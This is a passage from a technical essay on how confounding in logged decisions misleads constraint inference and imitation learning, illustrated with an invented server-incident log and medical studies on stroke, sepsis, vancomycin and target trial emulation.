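An agent that forces restarts only as often as the engineers did isn't safe either. If it forced restarts in 1,040 of the incidents, chosen at random, it would lose data in about 335 of them, whereas the engineers lost data in 26.

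The right rule is never to force a restart without a fresh backup. A learner can't express this rule without a record of the backups. If it forbids forced restarts everywhere, it wrongly forbids them in 20,000 incidents, and if it allows them everywhere, it wrongly allows them in 80,000.

Adding the missing column would let the learner express the rule, but some methods would still miss it. The engineers broke the rule 40 times, which would stop Scobee and Sastry's method from learning it. A method that used outcomes would have a better chance, because 16 of those 40 restarts lost data.

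### A useful action that looks dangerous

A second invented company also has a log of 100,000 incidents. Its engineers sometimes use failover, which moves work from a failing server to another. They can see whether an incident is severe, but they don't record its severity.

| | Severe | Mild | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Failovers | 500 (10%) | 95 (0.1%) | 595 (0.6%) |
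| Loss rate with failover | 20% | 0.5% | 16.9% |
| Loss rate without failover | 30% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Failover cuts losses by a third in severe incidents and makes no difference in mild ones. But the log contains only the last column, where failover looks about nine times as dangerous as the alternative. This is because 84% of failovers took place in severe incidents, while fewer than 5% of the incidents that engineers handled another way were severe.

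If the company used failover in every incident, it would lose data in 1.475% of them. If it never used failover, it would lose data in 1.975%. The true ratio is therefore about 0.75.

An agent that learned from the recorded loss rates would probably ban failover. That ban would have caused about 50 extra losses in the 500 severe incidents where engineers used it. Using failover in the other 4,500 severe incidents would have prevented about 450 losses.

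A cautious threshold doesn't solve the problem. A rule that banned any action with at least twice the usual loss rate would permit forced restarts at the first company, because they look only 1.25 times as dangerous as ordinary restarts in its log. The same rule would ban failover at the second company. Both decisions would be wrong, and nothing in either log would reveal the mistake.

### The asthma rule

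In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Transparent ML* that one method, which learned readable rules, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

The pattern was real because doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The rule predicted outcomes correctly for patients who received this care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made the prediction correct.

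A neural network was the most accurate method, but the researchers decided that it wasn't safe to use on patients and chose a simpler statistical model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that they later used a newer model that people could read and found that chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers believe the neural network had learned this too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-based method had found only the asthma pattern.

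Readable models make such errors easier to find if the reader already knows enough to be suspicious. Any doctor would question a rule that asthma protects people with pneumonia, but a rule that failover is dangerous would seem reasonable to most people who read the second company's log.

### An improvement that disappeared in a stroke registry

Severity can also mislead a learner through the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee tested whether machine learning could improve on doctors' choice of drugs after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. Using 421 facts about each patient, the algorithm chose among six treatments, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The treatments were mostly combinations of statins, which lower cholesterol,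 and drugs that prevent clots.

The standard reward came mainly from the patient's disability three months later, on the modified Rankin scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death:

$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3 \cdot [\text{death}] + 0.1 \cdot [\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A smaller reward depended on how the stroke's severity changed in the first 24 hours, although about 80% of records lacked this information.

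A patient's disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how bad the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to forecast the three-month disability score (mRS) from 743 facts that did not include treatment. The forecasts explained 70% of the variation between patients. The adjusted reward, $-(\text{mRS} - \text{forecast})/6$, was positive only when a patient did better than forecast.

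The table below shows the six most important of the 14 versions of the reward. The improvement is the value of the learned policy minus the value of the doctors' policy, both estimated by fitted Q evaluation.

| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Three-month score compared with forecast | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
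| Three-month score and early worsening compared with forecasts | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year score | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| One-year score compared with forecast | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

With the early-worsening penalty, the estimated improvement was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which many researchers would consider strong evidence. Adjusting only the three-month score lowered the estimate to −0.0065. Adjusting the early-worsening penalty as well gave a fully adjusted estimate of +0.0025, which is compatible with no improvement.

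All these effects are tiny. The smallest difference that matters to patients is about one point on the scale, or 0.167 in these units, so even +0.0101 is 6% of that. Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning also gave little support for an improvement. In one, the estimated benefit shrank by 75% after the same adjustment, and in the other, no treatment significantly reduced the number of further strokes.

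#### Why the sensitivity check missed it

Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the improvement of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong hidden factor could be responsible. But the stroke's severity was recorded in the registry and influenced the result through the reward, a route that an E-value does not cover. The calculation also divided the improvement by its standard error, so a very small effect could get a high E-value just because the estimate was precise.

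But the reward can't be the whole explanation. A forecast based only on a patient's condition before treatment is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it should not change the difference in value between the two policies. If the estimated difference does change, the algorithm or the evaluation has probably failed to separate severity from the effect of treatment. The adjusted reward also left out the extra terms for death and good recovery, which could account for some of the change.

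A researcher may also build the reward for constraint inference from recorded outcomes. If unrecorded differences in severity make an unused treatment look more beneficial than it is, the algorithm may wrongly infer that doctors avoided it because it was prohibited.

### Imitating an expert who saw more

A learner may be able to detect that its records are incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, an ordinary algorithm may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

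Their method first finds the single reward that best explains the recorded choices. It then adjusts each patient's reward as little as needed to make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. The total size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

Benac and colleagues tried this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. When the algorithm's only input was elapsed time, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding variables with little information about treatment hardly changed it (13.56), but adding all 14 recorded clinical variables reduced it to 5.63. Even with all 14, the ordinary algorithm matched only 63% of the doctors' choices, while the adjusted one matched 89%.

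The method assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal, so it counts their mistakes as missing information. It also can't identify what is missing. Applied to the server log, it could show that something unrecorded might explain why engineers forced a restart in some incidents and not others, but someone would still have to find out about the backups.

#### The average of what the expert would do

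Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden influences that the expert can observe from those the expert can't. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data omit. Changing operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. A learner should try to reproduce the experts' response to the seasons and events but ignore the effect of the costs.

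They write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u_t^o$ is what only the expert saw, and $u_t^\varepsilon$ is noise that nobody saw. Since the learner doesn't know $u_t^o$, the closest it can get to the expert is the average of what the expert would do given the history $h_t$ of earlier situations and actions:

$$\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) \mid h_t\big]$$

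How useful this average is depends on the history. If the server log included earlier maintenance work, an agent might infer that an engineer had just made a backup. Without any such clue, the average policy forces a restart with a probability of 1.04% in every incident. That policy is the best available imitation of the engineers, but it would lose data about 335 times in 1,040 forced restarts, while the engineers lost data 26 times.

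The noise needs separate treatment, because it affects later situations and so becomes correlated with the history. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from $k$ steps ago has nothing to do with the present noise. They then look for a policy whose errors average zero given the older history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

This makes it possible to learn $\pi_h$ without copying the noise, and the method beat earlier causal methods in simulated tasks. The learner needs to know roughly how long the noise lasts, and the longer it lasts, the less the older history helps. The method also requires the noise to be added to the action, which makes sense when the action is a price, but less so when it is a choice between forcing a restart and leaving the server alone.

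#### Recorded variables that mislead

More information can also make imitation worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot navigating a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass reading. Wind disturbs the compass and also affects how hard the goal is to reach. In the demonstrations, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to follow it and steers the robot into walls when the wind changes.

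Their remedy starts from a causal diagram of the task. A rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion selects the recorded variables that block every non-causal path between an action and the final result. In the maze, it keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities but drops the compass. Tagor and colleagues made this practical for tasks of a thousand or more steps by considering only a short window of recent ones. On average, their algorithms achieved 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost always failed.

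The imitator had no data on which way the robot was facing, so it could not copy the expert exactly, but its other variables contained enough information to get it through the maze. The server log contains nothing that could replace the backup status. Someone also has to draw the diagram, and an engineer who knows enough to include backups in it could simply suggest recording them.

#### When the agent sees what the log omits

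An agent might be able to check for a backup itself, even though the log doesn't record whether there was one. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this situation, in which the learner can observe a circumstance while acting but not in the expert's data. It finds that the data are often useless for imitation if the circumstance is more or less common in the real world than in the data.

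Knowing the backup status at run time isn't enough for the agent to learn from the server log when to force a restart. Suppose it knows that 20% of the logged incidents had a fresh backup, but not which ones. The 1,040 forced restarts could come from engineers who force a restart in 5.2% of incidents with a backup and never without one, or from engineers who do so in 1.3% of incidents without a backup and never with one. The agent can see whether the current incident has a backup, but it can't tell from the log whether forced restarts belong with backups or without them.

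The recorded loss rate of 2.5% may also become out of date. Forced restarts would lose data 1% of the time if the company started keeping fresh backups of every server, and 40% of the time if it stopped making backups.

### When the log contains context that the agent cannot see

The opposite problem, called runtime confounding, is easier to solve. Here the records contain everything that affected the decision and the outcome, but a machine can't use all of it when it acts. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) gives the example of a child welfare hotline. Social workers hear the allegations in a call and decide whether to investigate. The agency keeps a record of the call, but a prediction system can't process it in time.

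Leaving the allegations out of the analysis would bring back the confounding. Coston instead proposes two stages:

1. Use all the recorded information to predict the outcome of the proposed action.
2. Average these predictions over the cases that look the same to the machine.

If $V$ is the information available at run time and $Z$ is the rest, the result is

$$\nu(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, V=v, Z]\;\big|\; V=v\big]$$

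On more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, two versions of this approach had lower estimated errors than a model that ignored $Z$ from the start.

With a backup column in the server log, the first stage gives loss rates of 1% and 40%, and the second gives 32.2%. An agent that can't check for backups would then have good reason never to force a restart, even though that ban is stricter than the right rule.

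Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. Each recorded decision gets the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{\pi_b(A \mid X, U)}$$

where $X$ is what the agent can see and $U$ is what only the log contains (for simplicity, the formula leaves out the history). To evaluate an agent that always forces a restart, the 1,000 forced restarts with a backup each get a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, and the 40 without one each get $1/0.0005 = 2{,}000$. The weighted number of losses is $10 \times 20 + 16 \times 2{,}000 = 32{,}200$ in 100,000 incidents, or 32.2% again. If an analyst left $U$ out of the denominator, every forced restart would get a weight of about 96, and the answer would be 2.5%.

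The correct answer depends almost entirely on 40 incidents. Each loss among them adds two percentage points to the estimate, so a few more or fewer losses would change it considerably. If the engineers had never forced a restart without a backup, the method would have no such incidents to weight and would fail for lack of support.

Even with correct weights, the agent still can't see the hidden variables while it works. The same researchers therefore estimate how much the policy's value would change if the agent could see each one. They tested this on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding six variables from the agent. Seeing the patient's disease subtype raised the policy's value by 6.05, while seeing each of the other five changed it by between −0.14 and +0.04. A company could use such a test to decide which checks an agent should make before it acts, provided the log already contains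 the results of those checks.

### Dose limits learned from sepsis records

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tried to learn constraints from real medical decisions. They used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, 14,313 of them for training. They were worried about high vasopressor doses. An earlier learning algorithm recommended more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute 7.44% of the time, while doctors gave that much only 2.27% of the time.

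Their method, the Constraint Transformer, uses a patient's history as well as their present condition, because doctors often treat patients in the same condition differently depending on what happened before. The researchers trained a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to generate treatment sequences with unrealistically high rewards. They then trained a cost function to be low on the doctors' records and high on the generated sequences, and used that function to train a safer policy.

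The resulting policy never recommended a dose above 0.11. Fang and colleagues consider this appropriate rather than too cautious, partly because a policy trained with a handwritten limit gave almost no vasopressors. But they also give the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2, so even the policy's highest recommended dose was near the bottom of that range.

This looks very much like a false prohibition caused by confounding by indication. Doctors probably give the highest doses to patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low on smaller ones, and many of these patients die. The paper cites a death rate of 90% at doses above 1 microgram, but that doesn't show how many of these patients would have died on lower doses. The method also assumes that the doctors made the best possible decisions, which would mean the high doses were right for the patients who got them.

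#### Tests that severity could explain

Fang and colleagues argue that the learned cost is meaningful because it rises with the death rate, a score for organ failure and lactate, a substance in the blood that indicates severe illness. They take the link with deaths as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But a cost that measured only how ill patients were would show the same pattern.

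They also selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, and looked at the half whose treatment was closest to the policy's recommendation. Of these, 60.0% had survived, compared with 58.9% for the same algorithm without a constraint, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. For vasopressors alone, the figures were 65.2% and 62.5%. This test favours low doses even if dose has no effect on survival. A policy that always recommends low doses will mostly match the treatment of patients who needed little, and these patients are more likely to survive.

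A third test, which used average blood pressure and an early-warning score called NEWS2, was meant to show that the cost captures hidden variables. But the 48 indicators given to the model included average blood pressure and nearly all the measurements that go into NEWS2. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the cost captures circumstances that doctors saw but nobody recorded.

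#### Rules that include their condition

Another option is to write the circumstance into the rule by hand. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) does this with treatment guidelines from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. One of its rules forbids high doses of vasopressors before the patient has had enough fluids. This rule has the same form as never forcing a restart without a fresh backup, and a computer can check it because the records include the fluids given.

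A learned policy without these constraints broke the guidelines 18.2% of the time, or 13.1% with a richer description of each patient. With the constraints, these rates fell to 7.8% and 5.3%. The clinicians broke the guidelines 7.9% of the time, but one can't tell from this rate alone how many of their violations were mistakes and how many had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

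## Comparing an action with the alternative people would have used

An analyst can't adjust for a circumstance that nobody recorded, but can sometimes choose a comparison in which it matters less. Drug-safety researchers do this with an active comparator, which is another treatment that doctors use for the same purpose in the same kind of patient. They check whether people on a drug fare worse than people on a different drug for the same disease, instead of comparing them only with untreated people.

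### Why non-users are a poor comparison

Most people who don't take a drug have no reason to take it, so comparing users with non-users is prone to confounding by indication. The comparison can also make a drug look better than it is. Lund, Richardson and Stürmer (2015), in *The Active Comparator, New User Study Design in Pharmacoepidemiology*, point out that people who look after themselves tend to get preventive treatments, while very frail people often don't. Several studies therefore estimated that flu vaccination halved older people's risk of death from any cause, an effect far too large to be plausible. Even in randomised trials, patients who took their placebo faithfully died less often than patients who didn't.

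In a well-known case, several observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts after menopause, but a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more cardiovascular events among women who started it. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) cites a common explanation that the earlier studies compared time on the drug with time off it in a way that no sensible trial would.

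Adjusting for recorded differences often isn't enough. Doctors choose a treatment based on how they expect the patient to do, and *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* points out that this expectation is one professional's judgment about one patient. Lund and colleagues trace the remedy to a 1987 paper by Kramer and colleagues, who recommended comparing a drug with another treatment that doctors could realistically have given for the same condition.

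The choice of comparison can change a result a great deal. The Finnish men on diuretics seemed to die of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the usual rate, but most of the excess came from furosemide and spironolactone, which doctors often give for the fluid retention of late-stage cancer. When the researchers left those two drugs out, the ratio fell to 1.25. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* recommends estimating the risk for every drug with the same use. If only one of them stands out, the drug itself is a more likely cause than the disease.

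### How a substitute cancels a hidden reason

Let $u$ be a circumstance that people saw but the log omits, $a$ the action under study and $a'$ its substitute. The two recorded loss rates are comparable if $u$ is equally common after both actions, in the same recorded situation $s$:

$$P(u \mid a, s) = P(u \mid a', s)$$

This is true when the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s, u)}{\pi_b(a' \mid s, u)}$$

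is the same for every value of $u$. The hidden circumstance may strongly affect whether people take one of the two actions, as long as it doesn't affect which one they take. Rain makes people much more likely to carry an umbrella and much more likely to wear a raincoat. If it raises both in the same proportion, the umbrella carriers and the raincoat wearers have been out in the same weather, and it is fair to compare how wet they got. Neither group is comparable with people who left home with nothing.

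### What makes a good comparator

Both actions should serve the same purpose. In *Comparator Selection*, Setoguchi and Gerhard expect less confounding when two treatments have the same use, similar reasons against using them, the same form (two tablets, for example) and similar side effects. Treating the same disease isn't enough. Olanzapine and aripiprazole are both antipsychotics, but olanzapine has worse metabolic effects, so most doctors try to avoid it in heavier patients. A study comparing their diabetes risk could make a drug look more or less harmful than it is because of its patients' weight. Comparing aripiprazole with ziprasidone would be fairer.

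The condition about side effects makes it harder to use this design to find prohibitions. Once people know that an action is more dangerous than its substitute, they start choosing between the two based on the danger, and the hidden circumstances no longer cancel out. The design therefore works best for harms that nobody yet suspects.

The two actions should also be ones that people use at the same stage of the problem. If doctors try one antibiotic first and keep another for infections that don't respond, the second will look worse because its patients are sicker. Her and colleagues warn that a new drug can go mainly to sicker or healthier patients even when it has the same official use as the old one.

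Finally, people must have had a real choice between the action and the alternative. Setoguchi and Gerhard suggest estimating each patient's probability of getting the treatment from the recorded characteristics and plotting these probabilities for the two groups. Where the plots don't overlap, patients would always or never have got the treatment, so comparing them risks serious bias. As an informal check, Lund and colleagues suggest looking at whether any recorded characteristic strongly predicts which of the two drugs a patient got. If none does, it is plausible that no unrecorded one does either. This is only an argument from analogy, and it fails if whatever guided the choice wasn't recorded.

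When a drug has no substitute, researchers sometimes compare it with a drug for an unrelated condition. Some studies have compared people starting statins with people starting glaucoma drugs, since both groups were well enough and careful enough to begin a preventive treatment. Her and colleagues caution that this approach may address differences in frailty or health care use but leave confounding by indication.

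### Vancomycin and kidney injury

Doctors have long disagreed about whether vancomycin, an antibiotic, damages the kidneys of intensive-care patients. Yasrebi‐de Kom, Jager and colleagues (2025), in *Vancomycin‐Induced Acute Kidney Injury in Intensive Care Patients*, examined the question using records from 15 Dutch intensive-care units from 2010 to 2019. Severe infection can itself damage the kidneys, so the researchers would have attributed some of the infection's damage to the drug if they had compared patients on vancomycin with patients on no antibiotic.

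The researchers compared vancomycin with six other antibiotics: clindamycin, linezolid, teicoplanin, meropenem, cefazolin and daptomycin. Their uses in Dutch guidelines overlap with vancomycin's, and experts consider them to have little effect on the kidneys. The records didn't contain the reason for each prescription, so the researchers had to assume that a doctor who started one of the drugs suspected a bacterial infection that the drug could treat.

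Of 30,510 admissions in which patients started one of these antibiotics, 1,809 met all the criteria, 887 with vancomycin and 922 with an alternative. These patients had no kidney injury or dialysis beforehand and had received none of the drugs during their first day in the unit.

The comparator did not make the groups identical. In the vancomycin group, 75% of patients were on a ventilator and 54% received furosemide, compared with 64% and 36% in the other group. The researchers therefore also weighted each patient by

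$$w = \frac{P(A = a)}{P(A = a \mid L)}$$

where $L$ stands for 48 recorded characteristics. A patient who got vancomycin despite looking like a typical candidate for an alternative counts for more than one, which brings the two groups' characteristics into line. A second set of weights allowed for patients who left intensive care, after which the records no longer showed what happened to their kidneys.

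| Risk of kidney injury | Vancomycin | Alternatives | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 days, adjusted | 10% | 10% | 0 (95% interval −3 to 3) |
| After 14 days, unadjusted | 29% | 24% | 5 (−3 to 10) |
| After 14 days, adjusted | 28% | 17% | 11 (4 to 19) |

The lack of a difference at two days is reassuring. The blood test for kidney injury lags by 24 to 48 hours, so most injuries found that early must have begun before the antibiotic could have caused them.

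The size of the later effect is less certain. Most of the risk factors were more common in patients on vancomycin, so one would expect balancing them to shrink the difference, but the adjustments doubled it. Yasrebi‐de Kom and colleagues report that the weights for leaving intensive care had a large impact, so the 11-point figure probably depends a good deal on how well they modelled who left and when. Higher starting doses went with a bigger difference than lower ones (17 points against 10), but the intervals overlapped widely.

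They also acknowledge that the two groups may have had different infections and that the six alternatives were probably not interchangeable. They consider the remaining bias small because the groups overlapped well and matched on recorded characteristics. They advise doctors to monitor vancomycin levels or consider another antibiotic where possible, which is much weaker than a prohibition.

### Forced restarts against snapshot restores

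In the server log, the obvious alternative to a forced restart is an ordinary restart, which engineers chose in almost 97% of incidents. But comparing the two is much like comparing drug users with non-users, because engineers had a fresh backup in 96% of the incidents where they forced a restart and in fewer than 18% of those where they restarted normally. In this comparison, forced restarts look 1.25 times as likely to lose data as ordinary ones.

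A snapshot restore is a better comparator. Suppose engineers turn to either action when an ordinary restart won't help, and check for a backup before both. The old backup records then show the following:

| | Forced restart | Snapshot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a fresh backup | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents without one | 40 | 80 |
| Losses with a backup | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Losses without one | 16 (40%) | 4 (5%) |
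| Loss rate in the log | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Loss rate if used in all 100,000 incidents | 32.2% | 4.2% |

Engineers are 100 times as likely to take each action when they have a backup, but they choose snapshot restores twice as often as forced restarts with or without one. The effect of having a backup therefore cancels out, so an analyst who has never seen the backup records can divide 2.5% by 1.2% and get a fair ratio of about 2.2. With only 50 losses in total, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1.25 to 3.75.

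That ratio holds for the incidents in which engineers used these actions. Over all incidents, forced restarts are about 7.7 times as likely to lose data as snapshot restores, because most incidents have no backup. The lower ratio applies to an agent that forces restarts only when the engineers would have, and the higher one applies to an agent that forces them in any incident. The analyst can't calculate the higher ratio without the missing column.

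The ratio of 2.2 also averages over two different cases. With a backup, the two actions are equally safe, but without one, forcing a restart is eight times as dangerous as restoring a snapshot. Had the engineers restored a snapshot in all 1,040 incidents where they forced a restart, they would have lost data about 12 times instead of 26. All 14 avoidable losses came from the 40 incidents without a backup. The comparison therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of forced restarts, but it can't produce the right rule, which is never to force one without a backup.

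This invented example also assumes that whether a backup exists doesn't affect which action engineers choose. Real engineers might notice that a snapshot restore is safer when there is no backup, and use it more often in those cases. If 400 of the 2,080 snapshot restores had taken place without a backup, their loss rate would have been about 1.8% and the ratio would have dropped to 1.4, even though neither action had become safer or more dangerous.

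### Harms that the comparison can miss

An active comparator shows how much worse one action is than another, but not how much harm either does compared with leaving things alone. When there is a backup, forced restarts and snapshot restores each lose data 1% of the time, so the ratio of their risks is 1, but it would also be 1 if each lost data half the time. Yasrebi‐de Kom and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing comparison antibiotics already known to do fairly little harm to the kidneys. A company would need similar outside knowledge about at least one of its actions.

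In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured the drawback of this kind of comparison in drug safety. They tried to rediscover the known side effects of seven antibiotics in US insurance claims. Their basic method compared each person's rate of illness in the 30 days after a prescription with the same person's rate at other times. They then divided the result by the equivalent figure for amoxicillin, which doctors prescribe for similar infections. Where there was enough data, adding this comparator raised the share of harmless drug and illness pairs correctly cleared from 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of known side effects detected from 73% to 45%.

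The pattern was stronger in UK general-practice records, which Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) studied in a companion paper. Using amoxicillin as the comparator raised the first figure from 77% to 89% and cut the second from 57% to 18%. Part of that drop came from wider margins of error, since a ratio of two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either. Drug labels are also an imperfect list of true side effects, but that applies with and without a comparator. In constraint inference, the same trade-off would mean fewer false prohibitions and more false permissions. Coste and colleagues conclude that active comparators are better suited to testing a particular suspicion than to searching through many drugs and illnesses.

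#### A list of drugs to avoid

Experts sometimes write prohibitions for medicines too. The EURO-FORTA list grades drugs for older patients from A (indispensable) to D (avoid) and includes better alternatives for the same condition. *Associations of potentially inappropriate medications in older adults with mortality and hospitalizations* (Degen and Schöttker, 2025) used data on British people aged 60 and over to examine whether drugs with the two worst grades were linked to more deaths within a year.

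After adjustment for 41 characteristics, people already taking such drugs died at almost the same rate as people taking none (ratio 1.01), but those who had reacted badly might already have stopped taking them. Among people starting a drug for any condition, those starting a poorly graded one died at 1.57 times the rate of those starting a well-graded one (95% interval 1.24 to 2.00). When the two groups were matched by the condition being treated, the ratio was 1.23 (0.80 to 1.89).

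Degen and Schöttker regard 1.57 as an overestimate because it mixes people with different diseases. They are probably right, but the matched analysis contained only 132 deaths, and its result is compatible with anything from a modest benefit to nearly double the risk. It also left out conditions, including dementia, for which the two groups were too different to match. The drugs to avoid in dementia include antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, which are some of the most worrying on the list. When a prohibition is strong, few people might have taken either action, so this kind of comparison tends to leave out the actions that people avoid most consistently.

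Deleting the standby copy is the extreme case because engineers never did it. The analyst therefore has no loss rate for deletion to put in the ratio, whichever substitute they pick.

### Substitutes in constraint inference

No published work seems to have tested active comparators in constraint inference, so using them there would extend a method from medicine by analogy. For each rare action, a learner could find the actions that people used for the same purpose in the most similar recorded situations. It would keep only the kinds of situation in which the records include both the rare action and a substitute, weight the records so that the situations are comparable for both actions, and compare the outcomes. If the rare action had much worse outcomes than its nearest substitute, it would become a candidate for prohibition. The learner could repeat the comparison with another substitute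 to check the result.

Comparing an action with its substitutes can also help show whether it is rare because people avoid it or because the situations that call for it are rare. Engineers forced a restart in only 1% of all incidents, but in a third of the 3,120 incidents where they chose either a forced restart or a snapshot restore. Forced restarts are therefore rare mainly because engineers seldom face that choice, and a learner that counted only those 3,120 incidents would have little reason to ban them on frequency alone.

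Suppose engineers had to free disk space in 500 of 100,000 incidents, and always removed old files or added storage rather than delete the standby copy. Those 500 incidents would be better evidence that engineers avoid deleting the copy than the other 99,500, in which hardly anyone would have wanted to delete it. They still wouldn't show why engineers avoid it or what deleting the copy would do.

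Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT is probably the nearest existing method, but its alternatives come from a model, whereas an active comparator is an action that people took and whose results were recorded.

Researchers could test this design directly in a simulator. They could give simulated experts a known rule and a circumstance that the learner can't see, let the experts choose among several actions with the same purpose, and count the learner's false prohibitions and false permissions with and without comparators. Varying how strongly the hidden circumstance affects the choice between substitutes would be most informative, because the design depends on that influence being weak.

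## Specifying the experiment that the log is meant to replace

The comparison between forced restarts and snapshot restores left some details open. If an engineer restarts a server normally, waits an hour and then forces a restart, which action does the incident count towards? Does a data loss during that hour count against either action? An experimenter would have to settle these questions before starting, and an analyst with a log can do the same.

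In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend that the analyst first draft the protocol of the target trial, the randomised experiment that would answer the question, and then imitate each part of the protocol with the records. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. If it works, analysing the records gives the same result as the experiment would have, apart from chance.

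### The parts of a protocol

*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of thiazides, common drugs for high blood pressure. Thiazides can dry the mouth, so they might cause tooth decay.

The target trial's specification starts with its eligibility rules, which admit adults with high blood pressure who have taken no drug for it in the past 180 days and have had no tooth decay diagnosed in that time. The emulation applies the same rules and also requires a year of earlier records, because a patient with no recorded prescriptions may just have no records. The rules can use only what was known on the day of entry. For example, a trial couldn't recruit only patients who will stay on the drug for six months, so the emulation can't select them either.

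The strategies are to start a thiazide alone or to start one of four other kinds of blood-pressure drug alone, at any dose. (The other drugs are active comparators, which also give every patient a clear starting date.)

The records cannot reproduce a trial's random assignment, because doctors chose which drug each patient received. The analyst therefore groups patients by their first prescription and adjusts for age, other illnesses, earlier dental visits and several other recorded characteristics. Baumeister and colleagues mention that obesity affects both the choice of drug and tooth decay, but their protocol's list of adjustments does not name it. Readers can spot this gap because the protocol lists its adjustments. The analyst should not adjust for a dry mouth that develops after treatment starts, since that is how the drug would cause tooth decay.

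Time zero is when a patient meets the eligibility rules, joins a group and begins follow-up. All three happen at randomisation in a trial, and on the date of the first prescription in the thiazide example.

The outcome is a first diagnosis of tooth decay. Follow-up runs from time zero until that diagnosis, death, disappearance from the records, five years or the end of the study, whichever comes first. Dentists and patients know whether the patient is taking the drug, which can distort the count of diagnoses. Hernán and Robins warn that doctors may look harder for breast cancer in women on hormones. Similarly, patients with dry mouths may visit the dentist more often and have decay found that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

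The causal contrast is the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not people keep to it. In records, its closest equivalent is the effect of starting the strategy. The per-protocol effect is the effect of keeping to the strategy throughout. Baumeister and colleagues estimate the effect of starting, which requires adjusting only for differences at time zero. To estimate the effect of continuing, they would also have to adjust for whatever made people stop.

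Finally, the analysis plan specifies the calculation, which here is the difference in the five-year risk of tooth decay between the groups, after balancing them with weights like those in the vancomycin study.

### What goes wrong when the clock starts at the wrong time

*Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (Fu, 2023) cites a review in which 57% of observational studies had immortal time bias and 44% had depletion of susceptibles. Both problems come from a misplaced time zero, and an analyst can avoid them without extra information about the patients.

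#### Immortal time

Immortal time bias arises when the analyst counts the time before people take an action as time after it. Suppose 100 servers freeze, and forcing a restart has no effect on data loss. Twenty servers lose data in the first hour. Engineers then force a restart on 40 of the remaining 80. In the second hour, 8 of those 40 lose data, and so do 8 of the other 40.

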